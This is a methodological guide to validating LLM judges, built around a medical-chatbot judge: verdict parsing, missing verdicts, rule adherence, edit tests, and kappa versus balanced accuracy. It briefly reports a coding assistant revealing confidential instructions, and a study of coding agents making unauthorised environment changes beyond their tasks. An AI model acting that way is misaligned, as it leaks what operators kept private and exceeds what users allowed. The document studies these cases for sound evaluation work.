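SAFE and UNSAFE cause the same problem, so the parser in *Context Over Content* (2026) looks for UNSAFE first. If it finds neither word on the verdict line, it tries common phrases such as "not safe", then a numerical score, and finally asks a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify the text. All 18,240 judgments received a label. But if the verdict line says "not safe", the parser finds "safe" and stops before it reaches the rule for that phrase. The second model can also introduce errors, since it may decide the case itself when the judge's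 text is unclear.

Neither PASS nor FAIL contains the other, but the company's judge writes about medicine, so a parser that ignores capital letters and word boundaries would find "fail" in "heart failure" and "pass" in "bypass surgery". Matching whole words fixes this, but the parser would still read "this reply does not FAIL the rule" as FAIL. It's safer to have the judge put its verdict on a separate final line and to parse only that line.

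Numeric scores also need careful parsing. The parser in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) takes the first standalone whole number from 1 to 100. This works if the output is just a score, but "on a scale from 1 to 100, I'd give this 72" becomes a score of 1. Taking the last number instead fixes this case but returns 100 when the judge ends with "72 out of 100".

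The company should save the raw outputs as well as the parsed verdicts. If it later finds a mistake in the parser, it can fix it and rerun the parser on the same text without paying for new judgments, which might also differ from the originals.

### How much of the error comes from missing verdicts

Laddha and colleagues provide enough data to separate missing verdicts from wrong ones. They tested 16 judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Two models, one of them also a judge, each attempted 32,412 problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge was given the resulting 64,824 solutions at each token limit.

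The labels came from a program that compared each solution's final answer with the known answer. It could match numbers and algebraic expressions written in different forms, and it compared letters for multiple-choice questions. Laddha and colleagues note that it may still misread some unusual notation. No people labeled these solutions, so the results measure how well the judges recognize right answers, not how they would do on questions that need human opinion.

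The reported accuracy counts an undefined verdict as wrong, so dividing it by the valid-verdict rate gives the accuracy among valid verdicts. For LLaMA-3.2-1B with ten tokens, this is 43.15% / 0.9402 = 45.9%. For Qwen3-0.6B with the longer limit, it is 76.37% / 0.9531 = 80.1%. The table adds two judges for comparison.

| Judge | Token limit | Valid-verdict rate | Accuracy, all outputs | Accuracy, valid verdicts only |
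|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 10 | 99.98% | 89.55% | 89.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 94.02% | 43.15% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8,192 | 95.31% | 76.37% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8,192 | 99.21% | 79.91% | 80.5% |

Phi-4, the most accurate judge in the study, made about 6,800 errors on 64,824 solutions. Only about 13 of those errors were failures to give a verdict, so nearly all of them were disagreements with the program. The same is true of the other leading judges, which all had valid-verdict rates above 99.8%.

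Better formatting alone wouldn't make LLaMA-3.2-1B an accurate judge. Even if every missing verdict had been right, its accuracy would have been only 49.1%. A judge that always answered "Correct" would have scored about 68%, because that share of the solutions was correct.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the missing verdicts matter more. It trails Qwen2.5-1.5B by 3.5 points over all outputs, but by only 0.4 points among valid verdicts. Most of the gap therefore comes from unusable outputs, and a clearer format instruction might close it. This comparison assumes that the missing verdicts would have been right about as often as the others. They may have come from harder problems, in which case 80.1% is too high.

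### What to do with unusable outputs

The company can treat its 20 unusable outputs in several ways, and the choice affects the result.

| Treatment | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | The score covers all 400 replies and combines missing verdicts with wrong ones |
| Drop them | The score covers only 380 replies and is never lower than if the 20 counted as wrong |
| Ask the judge again | More replies get a verdict, but the score now describes the judge with retries |
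| Assign a default label | Some of the 20 match the human label by luck |
| Constrain the output | Almost every reply gets a verdict, including some the judge would otherwise have declined to give |

#### Counting as wrong or dropping

Counting unusable outputs as wrong is the safest choice for the main accuracy figure, because a judge that returns no usable verdict has failed at its task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* does this and also reports accuracy among valid verdicts, so readers can see how much the unusable outputs lower the main figure.

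Dropping unusable verdicts is common, but it can change which system scores higher. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a system that answers questions about medicines. The "linear" version gives short, direct answers, while the "graph" version combines several claims in longer ones. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 30% of the verdicts on the linear version and 47% of those on the graph version were unusable.

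The researchers combined the judge's scores with measures of citation quality in one index. When they dropped the unusable verdicts, the graph version of the system led the linear version by 0.632 to 0.626. When they counted those verdicts as "No", the linear version led by 0.548 to 0.504. The ranking also reversed with a second judge, gpt-oss-120b. Both versions stayed ahead of most competitors under both treatments.

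Counting a missing verdict as "No" penalizes the graph version for the judge's failure, and dropping it assumes that the ungraded answers were as good as the rest, so neither treatment is fair to the systems here. With almost half the verdicts missing, it is better to repair the judge or its parser and grade the answers again. The case is different when a developer is testing the judge itself, because a missing verdict is then a failure of the system being tested.

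Dropping answers without a usable verdict also affects agreement figures. Wang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.873 between their two judges on the graph version, but this covers only the 1,871 of 3,772 answers on which both judges gave a usable verdict.

#### Refusals

Models sometimes refuse to judge text about subjects such as drugs or self-harm. Replies on these subjects may matter most to the company, since a reply about an overdose is more likely to be dangerous than one about hay fever. If the company drops the replies that the judge refuses to judge, the remaining sample is easier and safer than the chatbot's real traffic.

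*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether judges keep the same verdict when the prompt's wording changes, records refusals separately from malformed outputs. It leaves refusals out of its main consistency score because a refusal isn't a conflicting verdict. Counting refusals as a third label would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would get a perfect consistency score.

If refusals are left out, each judge is tested only on the items it answered. *JudgeSense* therefore also compares judges on the items that all of them answered, and reports a second figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement. A developer choosing between two judges for the chatbot could do the same. The shared items would show which judge gives better verdicts when both answer, and the second figure would also reflect how often each one refuses.

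#### Retries and default labels

Retrying is reasonable when the connection fails, because the judge has not yet answered and a second attempt does not favor it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* allows up to three attempts in such cases but does not retry when the output is invalid.

A company that retries invalid outputs in daily use can do the same in the test, with the same limit on retries. If each attempt had an independent 95% chance of producing a valid verdict, one retry would raise the valid-verdict rate to 99.75%. The real gain is usually smaller because the same difficult replies tend to fail again, and retrying doesn't help if the judge is set to produce the same output every time. The company should still report the rate for first attempts. It must not retry valid verdicts that disagree with the clinicians, because that would use the human labels to improve the judge's score.

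Default labels are harder to justify. With two permitted labels, assigning one at random would match the human label on about 10 of the 20 replies and add 2.5 points to overall accuracy. Bavaresco and colleagues used random labels this way. Always assigning PASS could add more if most replies are safe, even though the judge contributed nothing. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* has models revise their estimates over several turns and carries the previous estimate forward after repeated failures, which can make a model look steadier than it is.

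Giving unreadable judge outputs a default label outside the permitted set keeps them from being counted as real verdicts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels such outputs "unknown" and scores them as failures. None of the 72,620 judged outputs triggered this rule, but setting it in advance meant the researchers could not choose how to treat unreadable outputs after seeing which choice gave the better result.

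In daily use, the company may reasonably block any reply that has no verdict or send it to a clinician. That protects patients, but in the validation those replies should still count as missing verdicts, not as correct FAILs.

#### Constraining the output

Some software can restrict a model's output to a set format. For the company's judge, it could block every token that doesn't lead to PASS or FAIL. This removes most parsing problems and raises the valid-verdict rate to nearly 100%.

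The constraint guarantees a label, but the decision behind it may still be unsound. A judge that would have refused or asked for missing information now has to pick one of the two words. If the format leaves no room for an explanation, the judge also can't reason in writing first, which may make its verdicts worse on harder items. The company could allow free text before a constrained final line, or add a third option such as CANNOT JUDGE and count it separately. Either change creates a new judge, which the company would have to test again on items it hadn't used to choose the format.

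In the example, the company keeps the original outputs and counts the 20 without a verdict as wrong in its overall accuracy, which is the valid-verdict rate multiplied by task alignment. It also checks the human labels for those 20 replies. If the clinicians marked a much larger share of them as failing than of the other 380, the judge is disproportionately returning no verdict on the replies it was meant to catch, and the 95% valid-verdict rate makes it look more reliable than it is.

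## Testing whether the judge applies the criterion it was given

The company has a literal label for all 400 replies and a usable verdict on 380 of them. It can now check whether the judge followed the rule in its prompt, whatever the clinicians think of that rule. The measure is criterion adherence:

criterion adherence = valid verdicts that equal the literal label (J = R) / all valid verdicts

The judge's verdict matches the literal label on 361 of the 380 replies, so criterion adherence is 95%. On the other 19, the judge either passed a reply that doesn't advise seeing a doctor or failed one that does.

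A judge might score 95% without looking for advice to see a doctor. It could do well by passing replies that sound cautious, because they often contain that advice. The company can test for this by changing the rule or a reply and checking whether the verdict changes when it should.

### Comparing verdicts with literal labels

Like agreement with human labels, this overall share can be high for a judge that passes everything if most replies have the literal label PASS. The company should therefore calculate how often the judge passes replies whose literal label is PASS and how often it fails replies whose literal label is FAIL. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, and it is 50% for any judge that always gives the same verdict.

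*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as web search. In each of the benchmark's 2,458 items, the judge gets one agent's output and one requirement and decides whether the output meets it. The output is a research report in 1,615 items and the full record of a coding session in the other 843. The reports average about 7,100 tokens and the coding records about 49,400, so the evidence can be hard to find.

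The annotators' instructions would work well for collecting R in other studies. Annotators could not add requirements that the rubric didn't state. They accepted paraphrases unless the rubric demanded an exact term or value, and they did not count planning to do something as doing it. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date specified. Two groups labeled every item separately and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers rechecked the rest.

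Of the 18 models tested, Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview did best on the research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4%. The two groups of annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges did about as well as people. The comparison slightly favors the people, because their labels became the final ones wherever the two groups agreed.

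The coding items also show why accuracy alone isn't enough. The agents had met 698 of the 843 requirements, so a judge that always answered yes would have been right 83% of the time.

#### Two typical errors

A judge can apply a criterion similar to the one in its prompt instead of the one it was given, as in this condensed example from the study, which is based on a real item. A coding assistant was required not to quote or paraphrase its own instructions. When a user asked it to paste a secret key, the assistant refused, but it revealed a confidential rule from those instructions while explaining why. The judge said the assistant had met the requirement because it had kept the key secret.

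Peng and colleagues read the leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main errors. In "partial satisfaction", the judge accepts an output that meets only part of the requirement. In "requirement expansion", it applies a condition the requirement doesn't mention, such as particular wording or an explanation.

Both could occur with the company's one-sentence rule. The judge might accept "keep an eye on it" as advice to see a doctor, or it might fail a reply that says to see a doctor but not how soon. The company should read all 19 mismatches and sort them into these two kinds. If the judge mostly accepted vague advice, the company can add examples of advice that doesn't count. If the judge mostly added requirements, the company can try telling it to require nothing beyond the rule.

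A judge's strictness can also depend on the task. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements on the coding items, but on the research reports it tended to accept partial reasoning and near matches. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive on coding and strict on research. These two models and Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview also made errors on largely different items, with an average overlap of 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. The company can't assume a judge that was strict in someone else's test will be strict with medical replies.

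#### Harder items and missed violations

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on 3,486 items from ordinary chatbot conversations, again one requirement at a time. They classed 2,034 items as easy and 1,452 as hard. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that many benchmarks have used as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy items but only 56.0% on the hard ones. The best scores on the hard items were 84.8% for o3 and 83.0% for Gemini-3-Pro.

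Language models, not people, supplied these labels. Four models judged each item, and those on which all four agreed after a closer look went into the easy set. When the models still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the other models' reasons and judged the item again. It went into the hard set only if these two agreed.

Since o3 helped set the hard labels, its first place there partly reflects agreement with itself. People who checked 160 items from both sets agreed with 85% of the labels, so o3's lead of less than two points over Gemini-3-Pro is weak evidence that it is the better judge. GPT-4o's low score is harder to dismiss, because Gemini-3-Pro, which did not arbitrate the labels, scored 27 points higher.

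Judges may also recognize compliance more reliably than they catch violations. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people check whether chatbot responses followed each constraint in the user's instructions, then gave judges the same task. They scored the judges with F1, which is high only if a judge finds most cases of a given kind and raises few false alarms. Gemini-3-Pro, the best judge, scored 0.909 on constraints that the response followed and 0.681 on those it violated. People scored 0.923 and 0.744, respectively.

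Part of that gap arises because only about a quarter of the constraints were violated, and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer class. A judge that was right on 85% of both classes would have an F1 of about 0.89 on satisfied constraints and 0.74 on violated ones. Gemini-3-Pro's gap is wider than that, so it seems to miss violations more often than compliance. If the company uses the judge to catch bad replies, it should look at the rate for R = FAIL before the overall 95%.

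#### Testing the judge as it will run

The number of criteria in one prompt can change the judge's accuracy. Pan and colleagues compared judging one requirement per call with judging a whole checklist at once. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning first, its balanced accuracy was 82.2% with single requirements and 70.4% with the checklist. Without the reasoning, the figures were 75.5% and 63.4%.

Peng and colleagues found a similar loss on the coding items, where every model they tested did worse with four or five requirements per call, often by more than ten points. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small and in both directions. A company that plans to check ten rules in one call therefore has to measure adherence with all ten in the prompt, even though testing them one at a time would give results that look better.

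Running the judge several times doesn't replace the literal labels. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had judges repeatedly check computer-written performance reviews and career statements against rules such as a word limit. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But on rules that required counting, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of the runs, because the judges reported different counts.

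The verdicts may still have been right. The method treated 155 and 156 words as different justifications, although either count puts a text under 200 words. But the result does show that a judge can repeat a verdict reliably even when it doesn't count reliably. Shergadwala recommends leaving such rules to ordinary code. A program that can produce R exactly judges that rule better than a language model does.

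Checking the company's rule takes some interpretation, because a reply can advise seeing a doctor in many ways. The company could ask the judge to quote the sentence that contains the advice, and have a program check that the sentence appears in the reply. This would catch invented quotations, but a real quotation may still not be advice to see a doctor.

### Changing the instruction

If the rule in the prompt determines the judge's verdicts, changing the rule should change the verdicts on the same replies. The simplest version of this test varies how much instruction the prompt contains.

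Murugadoss and colleagues did this with eight datasets that had human scores for 34 qualities in total, such as fluency, empathy and logical correctness. Their prompts ranged from a bare request for a quality score to a full rubric. For comparison, they used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model and involves no instructions. Text that resembles the model's training data tends to have low perplexity. If perplexity matches human scores as well as a prompted judge does, the judge may be rewarding familiar-looking text.

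The table gives the correlation with human scores for four of the models, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

| Model | Perplexity, no prompt | "Quality" only | Quality named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not measured | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

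Naming the quality helped most models, but the full rubric added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo and made Phi-3 worse. Overall, Murugadoss and colleagues put the gain from more detailed rubrics at no more than 4%. One exception was a collection of machine-written stories, where the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the barest prompt to 0.340 with the full rubric, perhaps because the rubrics covered less common qualities that a model can't guess from the name.

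All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current judges. Testing newer models with the same design also wouldn't show why a rubric fails to raise the correlation. The judge may ignore the rubric, or it may already score the way the rubric describes. Murugadoss and colleagues favor the second explanation for GPT-4 Turbo. Testing it would require instructions that contradict the model's usual judgment, which they left for future work.

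*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of LLM judges, cites work by Hu and colleagues in which models often relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. It adds that models often confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. A developer can check for this by having the judge score answers that are well written but off topic. If it gives them high marks for relevance as well as fluency, it is confusing the two qualities.

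#### Stricter and more lenient instructions

Peng and colleagues used newer models to compare their usual prompt with a strict version on a fifth of their items. The strict version told the judge to answer no if the output met the requirement only implicitly or ambiguously. On coding, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2 points.

A judge that obeyed the strict prompt by rejecting anything implicit could score lower, because the labels stayed the same and the annotators had accepted clear paraphrases. The scores therefore don't show that the strict prompt suits one model and not the other. It would be more informative to count the verdicts that changed in each direction. Apart from random variation, a stricter instruction should change some verdicts from yes to no and none from no to yes.

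The same difficulty affects an experiment by Laddha and colleagues, who also had their small judges check the solutions with one of six personas added to the prompt. The "lenient" persona told the judge to give partial credit and forgive errors. The table shows the judges' accuracy with the ten-token limit.

| Judge | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% |
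| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% |

Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across all six personas. Laddha and colleagues treat the personas as attempts at manipulation and conclude that the stronger judges resist them. That reading is fair if the persona is noise, but they put it in the system prompt, where developers normally put instructions. If a developer wants the judge to give partial credit, a judge whose verdicts don't change has failed to follow the instruction, and LLaMA-3.1-8B may have come closer to following it.

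Accuracy can't show which reading is right, because the program that supplied the labels didn't take the persona into account. It also doesn't show how many verdicts changed. A more lenient judge accepts more wrong solutions, which lowers its accuracy, but it also accepts more correct ones, which raises it, and the two effects can cancel out. Qwen3-4B became more accurate under both the strict and the lenient persona, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show which instruction a judge followed.

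Deciding before the test what the literal label should be under the new prompt avoids this problem. If the company adds "be lenient when the advice is vague" to its judge's instructions, R changes for the vague replies, and the verdicts should change with it. If "please grade this leniently" appears inside a chatbot reply, it is part of the material to be graded, so R stays the same and the judge should ignore the request.

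#### Reversing the rule

The company can run a sharper test by reversing its rule to "FAIL if the reply advises seeing a doctor" and PASS otherwise. This needs no new annotation, because each literal label flips.

A judge that applies whichever rule it receives should again match about 95% of the literal labels. If the judge instead gives the same 380 verdicts as before, it will match the new labels only on the 19 replies where it disagreed with the old labels, and its adherence will fall from 95% to 5%. A result in between would suggest that the judge follows the reversed rule on some replies and gives its usual verdict on others.

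A judge that applies the sensible version of the rule faithfully may still do poorly on the reversed one, because the reversed rule penalizes good medical advice. The company can therefore add a neutral rule that has little to do with medical quality, such as "FAIL if the reply contains no numbers", and use a program to label the replies. If the judge follows the neutral rule but not the reversed one, it can apply a rule from the prompt but has trouble when that rule conflicts with its own standard for a good reply.

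It also helps to remove the rule and ask the judge only whether the reply is good enough to pass. If nearly all the verdicts stay the same, the original 95% is weak evidence that the judge used the rule, since it would have given those verdicts anyway. If many change, the rule was having an effect.

### Changing the item

The company can also keep the prompt fixed and make a small change to the reply. Some changes should alter the verdict and others should not, so this test produces two figures:

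- **Invariance** is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- **Responsiveness** is the share of meaningful edits, those that change the correct verdict, after which the judge's verdict changes too.

Neither figure is informative alone. A judge that passes everything has perfect invariance and zero responsiveness, because no edit changes its verdict. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the opposite scores.

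In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how seven judges responded to meaningful and harmless edits in four domains. The judges had to assess whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. A meaningful edit might change "the method may improve performance in this basin" to cover all basins, or to state that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Harmless edits changed the formatting, formality or clause order.

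One family of language models wrote the edits and another checked them, and the judges came from neither family. Three people then decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers kept only the edits whose effect a majority confirmed, which left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher.

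On average, the judges kept their verdict after nearly all the harmless edits (invariance 0.945), but they changed it after only about a third of the edits that should have changed it (responsiveness 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest responsiveness, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

Verdicts changed after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", but after only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". Every judge responded more, on average, to edits that made a claim cover more cases than to edits that made it sound more certain.

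These results probably understate the judges' sensitivity somewhat. A judge may detect that a claim is stronger and change its score, but this counts as no response unless the score crosses the cut-off. Most of the seven judges were also small or inexpensive models, and larger ones might do better. Even so, testing only with harmless edits, as many studies of judge bias do, would have made these judges look very dependable.

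Harmless edits can be hard to write. When the model padded sentences, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence doesn't support. Chen and colleagues fixed this with a program that rejected such phrases, but the annotators still disagreed about whether added detail changed a claim. The researchers dropped both types of edit that lengthened the text. People therefore need to check harmless edits as carefully as meaningful ones.

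#### Edits for the company's judge

For criterion adherence, an edit is meaningful if it changes the literal label R. The company can choose edits that change R but not the human label H, or edits that change H but not R. Its replies about ibuprofen and cetirizine can supply both kinds.

| Edit | Literal label R | Human label H |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen: delete the advice to see a doctor | PASS becomes FAIL | Stays FAIL |
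| Ibuprofen: replace the suggestion to take it with a warning against combining it with warfarin | Stays PASS | FAIL becomes PASS |
| Cetirizine: add advice to see a doctor if the drowsiness continues | FAIL becomes PASS | Stays PASS |
| Either reply: change only the formatting | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A judge that applies the written rule changes its verdict only when the advice to see a doctor is added or removed. If adding the warning about warfarin changes the verdict, the judge is responding to medical content that the rule doesn't mention. Clinicians might welcome that, but the judge is then no longer following its prompt.

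A few dozen edited replies would be enough to reveal a judge that mostly ignores the rule. Readers should relabel each edited reply, because deleting one sentence may leave similar advice elsewhere. If the company might revise the prompt after seeing the results, it should edit replies from its development set, not the 400 test replies.

### Why agreement with people can't replace these tests

A judge can agree with people without using the criterion in its prompt, so checking how often it matches existing human labels doesn't show whether it applies that criterion.

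Murugadoss and colleagues found that, for qualities to do with how a text reads, such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with the human scores, compared with 0.44 for the prompted judges. Perplexity is calculated without a rubric, so this correlation can't come from following one. Perplexity correlated with the human scores because people tended to prefer text to which the models assigned high probability.

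Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on the human votes from MT-Bench to guess which of two answers people preferred, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors were right for 67.4% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A judge could therefore reach a fair level of agreement with the human votes on this dataset by favoring the same features, regardless of the criterion in its prompt.

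Such a judge causes problems when the company changes its criterion. If the company rewrites the rule so that replies about common hay fever tablets no longer need to advise seeing a doctor, a judge that relies on its own standard for a good reply will keep grading replies as before. The company could not have detected this problem from the judge's earlier agreement with the clinicians, because the old rule and the judge's own standard led to the same verdict on most replies.

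The company can also use the literal labels to see how much it could gain from making the judge follow the rule more closely. Even if the judge applied the rule perfectly, only 19 of its 380 verdicts would change.

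## Scoring the judge's verdicts against the human labels

The company can now measure task alignment, the share of the judge's valid verdicts that match the clinicians' labels (J = H). The judge matches the clinicians on 295 of the 380 replies with a valid verdict, or 77.6%. This measure, called percent agreement, is easy to understand and works for any fixed set of labels. But it doesn't show which replies the judge gets wrong, or whether the judge does much better than one that never reads them.

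### Which replies the judge gets wrong

A confusion matrix counts each combination of verdict and human label:

| | Judge: FAIL | Judge: PASS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: FAIL | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clinicians: PASS | 45 | 235 | 280 |
| Total | 105 | 275 | 380 |

A judge that passed every reply would match the clinicians on 280 of them, or 73.7%. The company's judge beats this trivial baseline by only 15 replies. It is still far more useful, because it catches 60 dangerous replies and the baseline catches none. Two separate rates make this visible:

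- **Sensitivity** is the share of the clinicians' FAILs that the judge also fails: 60/100 = 60%.
- **Specificity** is the share of the clinicians' PASSes that the judge also passes: 235/280 = 83.9%.

Sensitivity refers to the FAIL class here because the company wants to detect dangerous replies. Choosing PASS as the class to detect swaps sensitivity and specificity, so a report should state which class was chosen.

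The company also needs to know how often each verdict is right. The clinicians agree with 60 of the judge's 105 FAILs, so its precision on FAIL is 57.1%. The clinicians fail 40 of the 275 replies the judge passes, or 14.5%.

The overall failure rates don't show these disagreements. The judge fails 27.6% of the replies and the clinicians fail 26.3%, but these rates are close only because 45 false alarms nearly cancel out 40 misses.

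### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. To get p_e, we assume that the judge and the clinicians keep their own shares of PASS and FAIL but assign them independently. They would then both choose FAIL on 100/380 × 105/380 of the replies and both choose PASS on 280/380 × 275/380. These add up to a p_e of 60.6%, so kappa is (0.776 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) = 0.43. The judge achieves 43% of the possible improvement over chance.

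Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but the words vary, so the number is safer to rely on. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several judges to confirm failures in other models, describes 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, calls 0.68 and 0.75 substantial.

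### When failures become rare

Suppose the company improves its chatbot until clinicians would fail only 5% of the replies. If the judge keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, the other figures change as follows:

| | FAIL on 26.3% of replies | FAIL on 5% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Agreement | 77.6% | 82.7% |
| Agreement if always PASS | 73.7% | 95.0% |
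| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Precision of FAIL verdicts | 57.1% | 16.4% |

The judge treats each kind of reply exactly as before, but more of the replies are now acceptable. Agreement rises because the judge is better at recognizing acceptable replies than unacceptable ones. Kappa falls because chance agreement has risen from 60.6% to 78.6%. Someone who tracked only one of these metrics would wrongly conclude that the judge had improved (from agreement) or become much worse (from kappa).

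The fall in precision does affect the company, though, because about five in six FAIL verdicts are now false alarms. A clinician who reviews them will spend most of the time on harmless replies.

### The dispute over kappa

High agreement with a low kappa is common enough to have a name, the kappa paradox, and researchers disagree about what to do with it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because its validation sets deliberately contain far more of one label. *RupeeBias* (2026) does the same for a check of translations that the validators nearly always found acceptable. Both use the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) instead:

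PABAK = (k × p_o − 1) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of labels. With two labels, PABAK is twice the agreement, minus 1, so it doesn't depend on how common each label is. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* also reports Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic that stays high when nearly all the labels are the same.

Kappa can be uninformative. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), it was exactly zero on some sets where one of two annotators had used only the more common label. If one person always chooses PASS, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the other person's share of PASSes, so the formula gives zero whether that share is 60% or 99%.

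Other studies prefer kappa for this kind of skewed data. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found 95.1% agreement between AI providers where chance alone would give 93.0%, and calls the resulting kappa of 0.29 "more honest" than the raw figure. The psychosis study chose kappa over F1 because it expected mostly negative ratings. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both chance-corrected and raw agreement so readers can distinguish inconsistent judging from the effect of a rare label.

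Whether PABAK is suitable depends largely on what it is used for. When two people check translations and accept almost all of them, their near-unanimity may be the main finding, and PABAK conveys it. But PABAK can mislead when an LLM judge has to find rare failures. If the human labels are FAIL on 5% of replies, a judge that passes everything has a PABAK of 0.90, while the company's judge has 0.65. Kappa at least puts them in the right order, at 0 for the judge that passes everything and 0.19 for the company's judge.

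#### Near-zero kappas in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents, AI systems that edit and run software, overstep their tasks. Three people labeled 200 agent runs for several kinds of violation, and the researchers compared the majority labels with the verdicts of three LLM judges. The table gives the results for two kinds of violation: failing to read the right files, and making unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages.

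| Judge | File reading: agreement | File reading: κ | Environment: agreement | Environment: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5% | 0.85 | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 0.08 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | −0.01 | 74.0% | −0.01 |

Do and colleagues mostly attribute the near-zero kappas to the kappa paradox, since environment violations were rare. That rarity explains why kappa is so sensitive here, but it doesn't show that the judges did well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the annotators on 98% of 200 runs, so it disagreed with them on four. If it had agreed with them on even one violation, kappa would have been above 0.3, so it must have agreed on none. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with the annotators on more than 98% of runs.

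The three judges' figures on the environment are consistent with each other only if the human annotators found one violation in the 200 runs and every judge missed it. In that case, Gemini-3-Flash reported 14 violations, all in runs where the annotators found none. One violation is far too few to show that a judge can't recognize violations, but the sample gives no evidence that it can.

Gemini-3-Flash then produced the study's main results, including environment violations in 53% of runs for one agent on one group of tasks. Readers who see only the 92.5% agreement may trust that 53% rate, while those who see only the kappa of −0.01 may dismiss the kappa as a paradox. The four counts of a confusion matrix would have shown that the check barely tested the judge.

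### The case for class-wise rates

Sensitivity and specificity each use items from only one human label, so making that label rarer doesn't change them by itself. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to prefer them, which applies when developers use a judge to estimate how often a model fails. If the true failure rate is x, the rate the judge reports is

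y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

For the company's judge, a true rate of 5% becomes a reported rate of 18.3%. Differences between chatbots shrink as well, because the judge multiplies them by

sensitivity + specificity − 1

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for any judge whose verdicts don't depend on the replies. The company's judge has an index of 0.44, so a new chatbot that reduced dangerous replies by 10 percentage points would appear to reduce them by only 4.4 points.

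Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it ranks judges in the same order as Youden's index but uses a more familiar scale. The company's judge scores 72.0%. With more than two labels, balanced accuracy is calculated by finding the judge's accuracy on the items with each human label, then averaging those accuracies.

They compare two judges on 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations:

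| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Judge B has higher accuracy, although a judge that never reported a violation would be 91.7% accurate. Judge B also has a higher F1 and a higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38).

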